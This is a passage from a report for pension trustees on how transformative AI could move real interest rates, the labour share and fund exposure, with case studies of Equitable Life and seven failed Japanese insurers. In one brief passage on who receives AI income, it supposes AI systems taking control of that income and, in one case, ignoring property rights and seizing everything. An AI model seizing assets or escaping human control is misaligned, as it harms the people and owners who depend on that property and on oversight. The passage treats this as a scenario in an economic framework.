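| Thirty-year real rate if growth is otherwise zero | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

If investors see an even chance of boom or stagnation, the long real yield is 3.3%, barely more than the 3.0% it would be if they were certain of ordinary growth. So a yield of around 3% is good evidence that investors are not sure of a boom, but poor evidence that they think one is unlikely.

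### Do real yields follow growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between growth and interest rates with a survey company's ten-year forecasts for 89 countries. They took real yields from inflation-linked bonds where they could, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. After adjusting for the risk of government default, they compared changes in yields with changes in forecast growth, from one survey to the next and over two and five years.

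Real yields rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage point for each percentage-point rise in forecast growth, with an average of about half a point. But changes in forecast growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in yields. The forecasts also moved very little. Chow and colleagues reasonably dropped every case in which forecast growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, to avoid distortion from outliers, but this leaves no evidence on how yields would respond if investors suddenly expected 15% growth instead of 2%.

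In their post, Chow and colleagues used bond yields to infer what investors expected from AI. The thirty-year American real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, within the next 30 to 50 years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

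Long real yields have risen since. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports a thirty-year American real yield of 2.7% in May 2026. Yields on ordinary British gilts have also risen, but they include compensation for inflation. Over roughly the same years, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2060 to about 2028.

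If AI caused the whole 1.1-point rise in American yields, the calculation used for the table would put the chance of an immediate thirty-year boom at about 28%, up from zero. That estimate is too high, because government borrowing and central banks also move yields, and none of the studies separates their effects from AI's over the whole period. The 2022 conclusion that investors had ruled out transformative AI for decades is now weaker, but a yield of 2.7% is still within the historical range.

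### A race to own the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts the highest rates. In its model, households know that AI will probably take over all work at some point, and that productivity will then grow by 30% a year. Households will control the AI, and receive the wages it earns, in proportion to the capital each owns on the day it arrives. Each household therefore saves to own more than the others, but because they all save equally, none gets ahead.

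Owners of machines receive a share of future wages and bondholders don't, so bonds have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

| Real interest rate at the start | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no race | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One year, with the race | 9.9% | 16.3% |
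| Thirty years, no race | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Thirty years, with the race | 12.2% | 12.5% |

Households in the model start out saving around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on AI's income being shared out according to capital holdings alone. If bonds earned the same share, they would be as attractive as capital, and their rate would follow the return on capital, which falls in the model as households save more.

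Actual yields are far below both rates the model gives with a race, and well below the 5.7% and 7.2% it gives without one. Either buyers of long bonds do not share the forecasters' views, or they do not respond to those views as the Ramsey rule assumes.

### Yields fall when AI companies release new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines shorter-term reactions. The July 2026 version measures how US government bond yields moved in the weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It includes the weeks before because some outsiders get to use a model early.

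On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), a first version covering only 2023 and 2024, had found a fall of more than 0.12 percentage points. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

To test whether this was chance, they measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time in windows of three weeks on either side of the dates, and 13% of the time in windows of six weeks. A stricter test, which makes no assumption about when companies release models, raises those figures to 8% and 15%. This is decent evidence that yields fell in the short term, but rather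 weak evidence that the fall lasted.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI around the time of the release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters expected faster progress, and showed no reliable change around the other 13. If faster AI progress means faster growth, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields should have risen around those 17 releases.

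A simple version of the rule with a smoothing weight of 2 implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth in spending by about 0.05 percentage points. Over thirty releases, that would total about 1.5 points, meaning AI progress had led bond investors to expect most of normal growth to disappear. More likely, something else explains the fall in yields, or the effect of each release faded.

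Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fall around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This could be because investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains, but thirty-odd releases are too few to establish that.

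### Is it the government's debt?

Lustig, Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* starts its explanation from the budget effect that Dynan and colleagues describe, in which faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when slower growth cuts revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents. Good news about AI therefore makes the government better able to pay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield.

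By one estimate, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, now about $32 trillion. If bond prices fully reflected this gain, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, but Congress spent the surpluses of the late 1990s on tax cuts in 2001 and 2003.

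Two of Andrews and Farboodi's other results count against this explanation. The cost of insuring American government debt against default hardly moved around most of the releases. The gap between company and government bond yields, if anything, narrowed around the releases that brought good news about AI, whereas it would have widened if only government bonds had become safer. This second result is weaker evidence, because good news about AI could make company debt safer too.

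In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, PIMCO also says that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, even if it raises growth later, partly because anxious people will save more. PIMCO manages bonds, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### What the spending on data centres implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. From this spending, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the companies must believe the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive, assuming they don't expect to lose money on the investment.

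More jumps of the same size may follow. The paper first assumes a 50% chance of a jump in each of 2029 and 2030, then uses share prices to estimate the chance at about 4% a year. By 2030, AI would add 5% to GDP if neither jump happens, 20% if one does, and 58% if both do.

The effect on interest rates is surprisingly small. If AI becomes nearly the whole economy and investors are moderately risk-averse (a risk aversion of 3), the safe real rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 0.4% to 3.5%. Before AI dominates the economy, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points and the equity premium by at most 0.6 points.

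In the case where AI is nearly everything, rare jumps add about 3.7 percentage points a year to average growth in spending, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a point. In any one year there is a 96% chance that no jump happens, and cautious savers care most about the years without one. The safe rate rises by almost 2 points if investors have a risk aversion of 1, and by less than 0.1 points if they have a risk aversion of 6.

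All of this assumes the companies are right about AI. Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending could be a bubble, in which case growth would be lower than they calculate and some of the companies' bonds might default.

### Whose growth is it?

Maresca has estimated both the highest interest rates in this debate and some of the lowest. In a May 2026 abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he reports that the safe rate could fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that scenario, the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%, and long yields fall slightly at every maturity.

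The two papers differ over who gains from AI. In the first, all households are identical, so a boom makes everyone richer. In the second, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, good news about AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds can expect to spend less.

Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate a household requires depends on how fast it expects its own spending to grow. On the hypothetical path where output grows 15% a year and wages stay flat, someone who lives on wages expects no growth in spending and will lend at 1%. An owner of machines, whose spending rises 15% a year, would require at least 16%. The market rate therefore depends on which of them buys the bonds.

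Chow and colleagues expect the owners' wishes to have the greater effect, because asset prices reflect people's wishes in proportion to their wealth. That seems right for most assets, but long government bonds have unusual buyers. Pension funds and insurers buy them to match promises, whatever they think of AI, and most of their members live on wages. This makes low long-term yields during a boom more plausible than the simple rule suggests. But AI companies' borrowing pushes yields up, because the companies will have to offer savers higher returns if they need ever more money for data centres.

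Growth also may not make an extra dollar less useful. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. If AI brings treatments and products that do not exist today, even very rich people may still want money to buy them and so keep saving. The rule also fails if people care only about how they compare with others, since a boom that lifts everyone leaves those comparisons unchanged. Chow and colleagues' paper discusses both exceptions.

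If AI makes the United States boom and foreigners can lend to it freely, American interest rates rise less than they otherwise would, and rates elsewhere rise too. A British or Dutch pension fund could face higher rates even if local wages didn't grow. That would help a fund that hadn't yet bought long bonds, because covering its promises would cost less and its wage-linked pensions wouldn't rise. If the whole world boomed at once, there would be no outside savers to hold rates down.

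### What each answer does to a long bond

In the table, a fund pays 100 for an inflation-linked bond that yields 2.7% and makes a single payment in thirty years. The yield changes immediately after the purchase.

| New thirty-year real yield | Where the figure comes from | Bond is now worth |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Ramsey rule, 15% growth for certain | 3 |
| 12% | Maresca, with the race for wealth | 7 |
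| 3.2% | Wachter and Wachter, a rise of half a point | 86 |
| 2.6% | Andrews and Farboodi, a fall of a tenth of a point | 103 |
| 0% | The near-zero safe rate in Maresca's later paper, if it lasted thirty years | 222 |

A matched fund that hasn't borrowed can pay what it owes in every row. In the bottom row, a fund that owed the same price-linked payment but kept its 100 in short-term deposits would have only 45% of what it needs.

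An endowment that pays salaries would do badly in the top two rows. The bond loses more than 90% of its market value, and if wages are growing too, the payment in thirty years will buy very little. An endowment that holds bonds to cover the next few years of spending doesn't need thirty-year ones. A five-year bond would lose about 35% if yields jumped to 12%.

Shares might not protect it on the day of the jump either. A share's price is roughly its yearly dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. Suppose a share pays 1, investors require 7% and dividends grow 3%, so its price is 25. If expected growth rises by one point to 4% and the smoothing weight is 2, the required return rises by two points to 9%, and the price falls to 20. The Chow, Halperin and Mazlish paper makes this point about shares in general. Good news about growth could therefore lower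 the prices of shares and bonds together.

The results of Wachter and Wachter are more favorable for funds with wage-linked or GDP-linked promises. In their model, investors demand a higher return on shares because shares pay best in a boom, when everybody is already rich. Such a fund needs money most in a boom, so it earns an extra return for holding shares it should want anyway. But it has to stay solvent until a boom comes, and at a 4% chance a year, there is a 29% chance that none comes in thirty years.

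### What would settle the question

A clear rise in forecasts of long-run growth would provide the best test, but official American forecasters still expect AI to add little to growth. If ten-year growth forecasts rose by a full percentage point in several countries, Chow and colleagues' estimates imply that ten-year real yields would rise by about half a percentage point. If yields stayed flat or fell, Maresca's later paper would look more convincing, particularly if surveys showed that spending by people who hold mostly safe assets was growing more slowly than the economy.

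Comparing countries could test the budget explanation. If Lustig and his co-authors are right, good news about AI should lower yields most where governments have large debts and can tax the companies that profit from it. In countries with small debts, yields should change little or rise.

Bond prices are likely to show trustees whether AI is raising interest rates before growth figures do, and a fund will already have made its gain or loss by the time economists agree on why rates moved.

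## Who will receive the income from AI?

Interest rates help determine the present value of promised payments, but the money for those payments has to come from somebody's income. A pension system funded by payroll contributions needs the gains from AI to reach wages, while a fund that owns shares needs them to reach the companies it has invested in. If most of the profits went to a few firms that had never sold shares to the public, both could run short of money during a boom.

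### The labour share since 1960

The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces one of the two official US measures of the labour share. It compares pay, including an estimate for the self-employed, with the output of businesses outside farming. By this measure, workers received 66.2% of that output in late 1960 and mostly 54–57% after 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Their share fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

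By the Commerce Department's measure, which leaves out the self-employed, employees' pay and benefits fell from 51.9% of all US income in 2024 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The year 2026 is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI can't have caused most of the long decline in labor's share, because more than half of the fall since early 2000, when the Bureau's figure was 63.9%, had happened by about 2010. But the recent drop has been quick. The Commerce Department's measure fell 2.3 points in roughly two years.

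Evidence that ties this drop to AI is thin. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) reports that output has grown faster than wages during a productivity boom. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of productivity growth. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" so far and may even have added jobs. He did see signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, which found that AI development lowers the labour share across Europe's regions, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026).

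AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips and computing make very large profits while others build data centres. Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, American profits rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while GDP rose 53.5% before inflation. But profits also rose 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels, and AI is unlikely to explain either. The part of the fall in the labour share that comes from the building boom should reverse if the boom ends, but the part that comes from automation probably won't.

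### Does it matter if everyone still has a job?

ITIF, a technology think tank, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking disagree about whether this threatens pensions and other programmes funded by taxes on wages. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology. In May 2026 it calculated that total tax revenue would drop below its starting level only if the labour share fell from 57% to about 52% in a single year, or to about 21% by the tenth year.

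Those figures look reassuring mainly because ITIF uses GDP growth that includes inflation, a little over 4% a year. It tests whether revenue falls in dollars, but a price-linked pension needs revenue that keeps up with prices. With real growth of 2% a year, the ten-year threshold is 39% instead of 21%. For a pension system that collects only from wages, the threshold is 47%, because contributions stop growing in real terms if the labour share falls to that level from 57% in ten years. That is a fall of about a point a year, roughly the pace of decline in the Commerce Department's figure since 2024. Two years is a short time, and statisticians often revise these numbers. If the pace lasted, though, American payroll contributions would buy no more in 2034 than in 2024, with many more pensioners to support.

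ITIF's calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the tax that owners would pay on the income that moved to them. That tax would help a government that can spend general revenue on pensions, but not a fund that receives only payroll tax.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking argued in September 2026 that labour's share of income could fall even if nobody lost a job. It relies on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which the share falls whenever machines take over tasks faster than the economy creates new tasks that suit people. The official labour share also counts executives' pay as wages, so it understates what ordinary workers have lost. The share of earnings below Social Security's taxable cap fell from about 90% in 1983 to about 83% in 2020. Raising the cap to cover 90% again would close between 22% and 28% of the programme's 75-year funding gap,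 depending on whether the people who paid more also earned bigger pensions.

The evidence so far supports the Institute more than ITIF, because the wage base has shrunk relative to the economy. ITIF is right that mass displacement hasn't happened, but the 57% labour share it starts from is already at the bottom of the 57% to 64% range it gives as normal since the 1950s.

Funds that own plenty of assets can also be exposed to wages. American public pension plans usually pay off their deficits with a fixed percentage of the government's payroll, and assume that payroll will grow. Governments that use AI will probably hire fewer people for the same work, as Randazzo argues in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, an article from Equable, an institute that tracks public plans. If a plan expects payroll to grow 3% a year for twenty years and discounts at 7%, but payroll stays flat, the payments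 will cover only about 79% of the deficit.

### Which owners get the money

Growiec and his co-authors work out who would receive the income if the labour share keeps falling. In their framework, production needs machines, including computers and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. More of the income goes to whichever is scarcer.

If AI remains a tool, human labour stays scarce. The software's share of income rises for a while, then falls towards zero, and the labour share settles at a stable level. The long-run outcome is the same if AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, though reaching it may take much longer. A payroll-funded pension system would survive both cases if it could borrow for long enough.

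If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income goes to zero. AI developers might do extremely well at first, but software is much easier to copy than the machines that run it, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips, data centres and robots. A fund that invests in the companies with the best models may therefore not own most of what AI earns. Barr writes that, depending on competition, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" whose gains go to its users, or a handful of companies could keep the gains. Cheap AI would be good for price-linked pensions but disappointing for anybody who had paid a high price for a developer's shares.

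In two stranger cases, no human owner receives the gains. Companies might let their AI systems manage the income from AI services because their competitors do, or the systems might take control of it. If the systems respected people's property, they would build up machines of their own, and a human economy and an AI economy would grow side by side.

For example, suppose AI systems own 1% of all machines today, and that their stock grows 15% a year while the stock owned by people grows 2%. People would still own 73% of machines after thirty years, but only 20% after fifty. A fund that held only human-owned companies would have seen steady growth throughout. It could easily pay a pension linked to prices, unless growth in the AI economy had raised the price of land and energy, but it would fall far short of paying one linked to GDP.

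In the other case, the AI systems ignore property rights and take everything, and people receive only what the systems allow. Growiec and colleagues set this case aside when they compare policies. Trustees can do the same, since no portfolio protects against it.

The framework describes technology but not how people save, so it gives no dates or odds. It also leaves out income from investments abroad. Whether foreigners or AI systems collect the gains therefore makes no difference to the residents of a country without AI companies, unless a sovereign fund like Norway's owns foreign shares for them.

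### Displacement risk

An investor who owns every listed share today still does not own the whole future economy, because some of it will belong to companies that do not exist yet. Suppose all the companies on a stock market are worth 100 today. Thirty years later the market is worth 200, but companies that did not exist at the start account for 80 of that. Someone who bought the whole market at the start and held it has 120, a gain of 20% over a period when the market's value doubled.

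Economists call this displacement risk, after a 2012 paper by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. Innovation often comes from new firms that take business from old ones, and today's investors can't buy stakes in those new firms before they exist. Shares in fast-growing companies offer some protection because they tend to gain when innovation speeds up, so investors accept lower returns on them.

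Much of an AI developer's growth in value can come before the public can buy its shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it began trading in November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). It sold a record $81.3 billion of shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), or about 5% of the company. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), a gain of about $14 billion for the buyers. All of the gains before the offering had gone to founders, employees and earlier investors.

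SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. OpenAI is still private and has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected at $1.4 trillion or more.

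Ordinary funds captured some of the rise. Alphabet, which has been publicly traded for two decades, owns Google's AI developer. Alphabet and Amazon bought stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft bought one in OpenAI, so anyone who held shares in those three companies also owned a little of the private developers. A fund loses less from displacement when the older companies it holds can buy stakes in the new ones.

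### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) presents a theory that displacement risk makes AI shares expensive. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper, including the model, the proofs and the text. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, gave the agents a page-and-a-half outline, set 25 tests for the drafts to pass, and corrected a few errors by hand.

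In the model, a household can buy listed shares but not the private stakes that founders and early investors hold. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less to spend. With the risk aversion the model assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as it was before the leap.

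Dividends on listed AI shares more than triple in the leap, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. Because AI shares pay most when the household needs money most, the household will pay extra for them. The table shows the price of each kind of share in years of dividends, assuming no risk that the leap kills everyone.

| Chance of the leap each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
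| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because no one would be left to collect the payout. If a fifth of leaps caused extinction, the figures in the bottom row would be 20.5 and 12.0.

Until a leap comes, this insurance costs money. At a 1% chance of a leap, the household's AI shares earn nearly 4 percentage points a year less than its other shares in the meantime. Whether a pension institution should buy this insurance depends on whether a leap would hurt its finances. A fund that owes price-linked pensions and holds matching bonds doesn't need it. A payroll-funded system does if its revenue would fall by a quarter along with people's spending. In the model, such a system could replace the lost revenue by holding AI shares worth about three years of contributions. Sweden's buffer fund is twice that size,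 though it holds many other assets. Social Security's reserves are smaller and are in government bonds.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Chen says that one of the paper's three propositions is wrong as written, though it concerns when households would want to stop AI development, and the share prices don't depend on it. The evidence that real AI shares carry this premium is weak. The main evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Growing earnings explain part of that gap, and a bubble would produce a similar one.

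The model also covers what a government could do if people can't buy the private stakes. In its most extreme version, the economy grows tenfold and the household's spending halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners, with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted, would let the household spend 3.5 times as much as before the leap. A pension system that can rely on such a tax needs the shares much less.

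### What American pension funds hold

The 25 largest American public pension funds have 8.6% of their assets in about 50 listed companies connected with AI, according to Randazzo. He puts the national total at $500 billion to $600 billion or more. The funds held the whole market as AI companies became a bigger part of it, and few decided to bet on AI. Staff at the $94 billion Los Angeles County fund found that it had become concentrated unintentionally, with 8% to 19% in AI depending on what they counted.

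The 8.6% figure understates total exposure. It comes from filings that omit private equity, private loans and shares held through outside managers, and it dates from early 2026, before SpaceX and Anthropic listed.

If AI shares halved and other assets held their value, a fund with 8.6% of its assets in AI shares would lose 4.3% of its total. A plan that was 80% funded would drop to about 77%, or to about 72% if it had 19% in AI shares. Neither loss would bankrupt a plan, but in a real crash other shares would probably fall too, and so might the tax revenue that pays for the government's contributions.

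The strongest evidence against a worried fund selling its shares comes from Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor who studied every American share listed between 1926 and 2016, about 25,000 companies. More than half of them returned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term government debt. About 4% of the companies accounted for all the wealth the stock market created beyond what Treasury bills would have earned, and 90 companies accounted for half of it. An investor who picked 25 companies at random would have had about a 36% chance of owning none of the top 4%.

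If AI works out as its developers hope, a few of today's AI companies will probably be among the next 4% of companies that produce most of the stock market's gains, and a fund that sold them to avoid a crash could miss most of a generation's gains. Because so few companies produce those gains, a fund that picks a handful of favourites could miss them too. Holding AI shares in proportion to the market seems the sensible default, with more only for institutions whose other income depends heavily on wages. A fund that holds less than the market's proportion should be able to say which promised payments this protects.

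Funds are also exposed to AI through companies that might lose from it. Randazzo lists logistics, finance, legal services, health administration and media, all industries where pension funds hold a lot of shares. A fund that sold its AI companies but kept its shares in these industries would still risk losses from displacement, without the AI shares that could offset them.

### Data that would settle it

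Wage figures are most useful when broken down by industry and age. If AI is replacing workers, the labour share should fall most in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and customer service, and young people's pay and employment there should fall first. If the fall in labour share is concentrated among chip makers and cloud companies, the data-centre building boom is the likelier cause, and a slowdown in that spending would test this explanation. A pension system can more simply track whether the pay it can tax is growing faster than prices and as fast as GDP.

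The biggest gap in information about ownership is in the funds' own records. Randazzo told Royal (2026), in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, that some public plans "don't have good regular reporting on where their public equities are". Los Angeles County's staff reviewed both its listed and its private holdings, and other funds could do the same.

Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, as listed chip makers and cloud companies already do. Investors can therefore compare how much of customers' spending on AI becomes profit for the developers, for the owners of the machines, or for neither because competition has cut prices. OpenAI's accounts will stay mostly private until it lists.

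## Which funds failed, which lasted, and why

Trustees can learn from pension funds, insurers and foundations that have already faced collapsing interest rates, hyperinflation, bankrupt employers and governments that wanted their money. Most of those that failed had relied on a promise or an investment that looked safe at the time.

### A guarantee that Equitable Life gave away

The Equitable Life Assurance Society, founded in London in 1762, was a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Most were saving for retirement. Equitable added bonuses to their savings each year, and when they retired they exchanged the savings for an annuity, an income for life. The annuity rate is the yearly income that each £100 buys. It falls when people live longer and when interest rates fall, because the insurer then earns less on the money it has yet to pay out.

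From 1957 to 1988 Equitable also promised a minimum annuity rate, typically £10 a year for each £100, as Baranoff and O’Brien (2016) explain in *Equitable Life U.K*. Anyone who could get more on the market was free to take it. This is an option, because the insurer bears a cost when rates are low and gains nothing when they are high. If a retiree has a fund F, the guaranteed rate is g and the market rate is m, the guarantee costs the insurer

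F × (g/m − 1)

whenever m is below g, and nothing otherwise. Equitable didn't charge for it. Market rates were well above 10% for most of those years, so the guarantee seemed to cost nothing.

Market rates dipped below the guaranteed rates at the end of 1993 and stayed below them from 1995. Part of each fund was guaranteed, but the rest was a final bonus, which Equitable's managers believed they could set as they liked. If a retiree insisted on the guaranteed rate, they cut the bonus until the income was no higher than it would have been at the market rate.

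The table uses a £100,000 fund, of which £80,000 is guaranteed and £20,000 is the final bonus. The split comes from a memo to Equitable's directors, reproduced in *Annuity Guarantees*, part of Lord Penrose's official Equitable Life Inquiry.

| Market annuity rate | Income if the 10% guarantee covers the whole fund | What that costs the insurer | Income under Equitable's method | What that costs the insurer |
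|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | £12,000 | £100,000 | £12,000 | £100,000 |
| 10% | £10,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 9% | £10,000 | £111,111 | £9,000 | £100,000 |
| 7.5% | £10,000 | £133,333 | £8,000 | £106,667 |
| 6% | £10,000 | £166,667 | £8,000 | £133,333 |

The cost of the guarantee also grows with the fund. At a market rate of 7.5%, the guarantee costs £33,333 on a fund of £100,000 and £66,667 if rising share prices double the fund. Rising shares and falling interest rates, which came together for much of the 1990s, are therefore the worst combination for such an insurer. In a later paper, Maresca suggests that an AI boom could bring the same combination. Longer lives also raise the cost. The life expectancy of a 65-year-old man rose from 14.9 years in 1975 to 17.6 in 2000, and a medical breakthrough would make any lifelong pension more expensive.

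### Equitable's missing buffer

Policyholders complained, and Equitable paid for a test case brought by one of them, Alan Hyman. The High Court sided with the insurer in 1999, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled against Equitable. The judges found an implied limit on the directors' power to set bonuses, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *House of Lords delivers Equitable Life judgement*. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to what Equitable owed. It failed to find a buyer and stopped selling policies on 8 December.

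The court ruling cost Equitable Life less than 5% of its assets of about £34 billion. Penrose concluded that a sound insurer would have coped. In its statement to Parliament on his report (Hansard, 2004), the government accepted that the ruling had set off the crisis but was not its only cause.

The larger cause was that Equitable had given away its buffer by paying out nearly all its earnings as bonuses. Its managers thought each generation of policyholders should get back everything its own money had earned. Two of its actuaries wrote in 1989, "We do not believe in the concept of an estate," meaning a reserve that passes from one generation to the next. At the end of 2000, the policy values in its letters to policyholders added up to £28.9 billion, but the assets available were £25.8 billion. The £3.1 billion gap was about twice the cost of the court case. An insurer that won't share risk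 between generations needs to tell people that their savings can fall, but Equitable's letters encouraged them to expect the full amount.

Equitable Life's managers had plenty of warning. In November 1993 a junior actuary told the chief executive that people might think the bonus method underhand. In September 1998 executives put the worst case at £1.5 billion but planned to reserve only about £100 million. The Equitable Life Inquiry found that directors heard that honouring the guarantees on the full funds would be "not tenable" because of the effect on solvency.

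For six years Roy Ranson was both Equitable's chief executive and the actuary responsible for checking that the insurer could afford its promises. None of the outside directors had relevant experience in life insurance, so few people were in a position to object to his decisions. In 1999 Equitable improved its reported surplus by £809 million by buying reinsurance, in which another insurer agrees to cover some claims. Under a private letter to the reinsurer, the contract would end if claims passed £100 million.

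Equitable never became insolvent, and it paid everything it had formally guaranteed. But it cut policy values by 16% in 2001, and some people's pensions fell by as much as 30%. Early in 2002, holders of the guarantees agreed to give them up in exchange for a 17.5% increase in their funds. For policies sold between 1975 and 1988, the guaranteed annuity rate had been about 25% above the market rate in 1998, so those policyholders gave up a benefit worth about £25 per £100 of their fund for £17.50, but their insurer was more likely to survive.

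In 2008 the parliamentary ombudsman found that regulators had failed to supervise Equitable properly. Parliament then compensated one group of annuitants in full and gave everyone else £775 million, or 22.4% of their estimated losses. Baranoff and O'Brien estimate that policyholders received roughly 93% of their claims in total, though their starting figures imply about 91%.

Long gilts would have risen in value as interest rates fell, but Equitable held too few of them. Its case strongly supports matching assets to promises, and it also shows the limits of an adjustable promise when members have never agreed to the adjustment.

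### Seven Japanese insurers

In the late 1980s Japanese life insurers competed to sell savings policies with high guaranteed returns. Nissan Mutual arranged for banks to lend customers the money to buy its personal pensions. It sold ¥730 billion of lump-sum policies that guaranteed 5.5% to 6% a year for 20 to 30 years, according to Sugino's *Corporate Governance and Mutual versus Stock Ownership*. Nissan Mutual's assets more than quadrupled between 1985 and 1989.

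Nissan Mutual bought shares and foreign bonds to earn that much. Japanese share prices then fell by almost half in ten months, and interest rates fell for years. An insurer that guarantees 5.5% a year on ¥100 for 25 years has to pay out ¥381, but if it earns only 2%, it will have ¥164. In March 2000 the largest Japanese insurers were earning about 2% on policies priced at 3% to 4%, and the shortfall cost them ¥1.6 trillion.

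Seven Japanese life insurers failed between April 1997 and March 2001. *Japan Life Insurers Insolvencies and Resolution Case Studies* (Okubo, 2015) gives their finances, and its figures match the Financial Services Agency's official summary, *生命保険会社の破綻処理の概要*. In the table, policy reserves are the sums already built up for policyholders.

| Insurer | Failed | Assets as a share of liabilities | Cut to policy reserves | Guaranteed rate afterwards |
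|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Mutual | April 1997 | 86% | none | 2.75% |
| Toho Mutual | June 1999 | 77% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Daihyaku Mutual | May 2000 | 80% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Taisho Life | August 2000 | 81% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Chiyoda Mutual | October 2000 | 79% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Kyoei Life | October 2000 | 84% | 8% | 1.75% |
| Tokyo Mutual | March 2001 | 90% | none | 2.6% |

The lower guaranteed rate hurt savers much more than the 10% cut. Suppose a Toho customer had ¥100 in her policy, with fifteen years to go at 5.5%. She expected ¥223. After the failure she had ¥90 growing at 1.5%, which came to ¥113. Prices in Japan hardly rose over those years, so her savings kept their purchasing power, but she received about half of what the insurer had promised.

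These cuts made the rescues affordable. Other insurers paid about ¥780 billion towards all eight failures, including one in 2008, and Okubo estimates that without the changes to contracts they might have paid ¥6 trillion. Chiyoda, Kyoei and Tokyo Mutual needed no outside money once their guaranteed rates came down.

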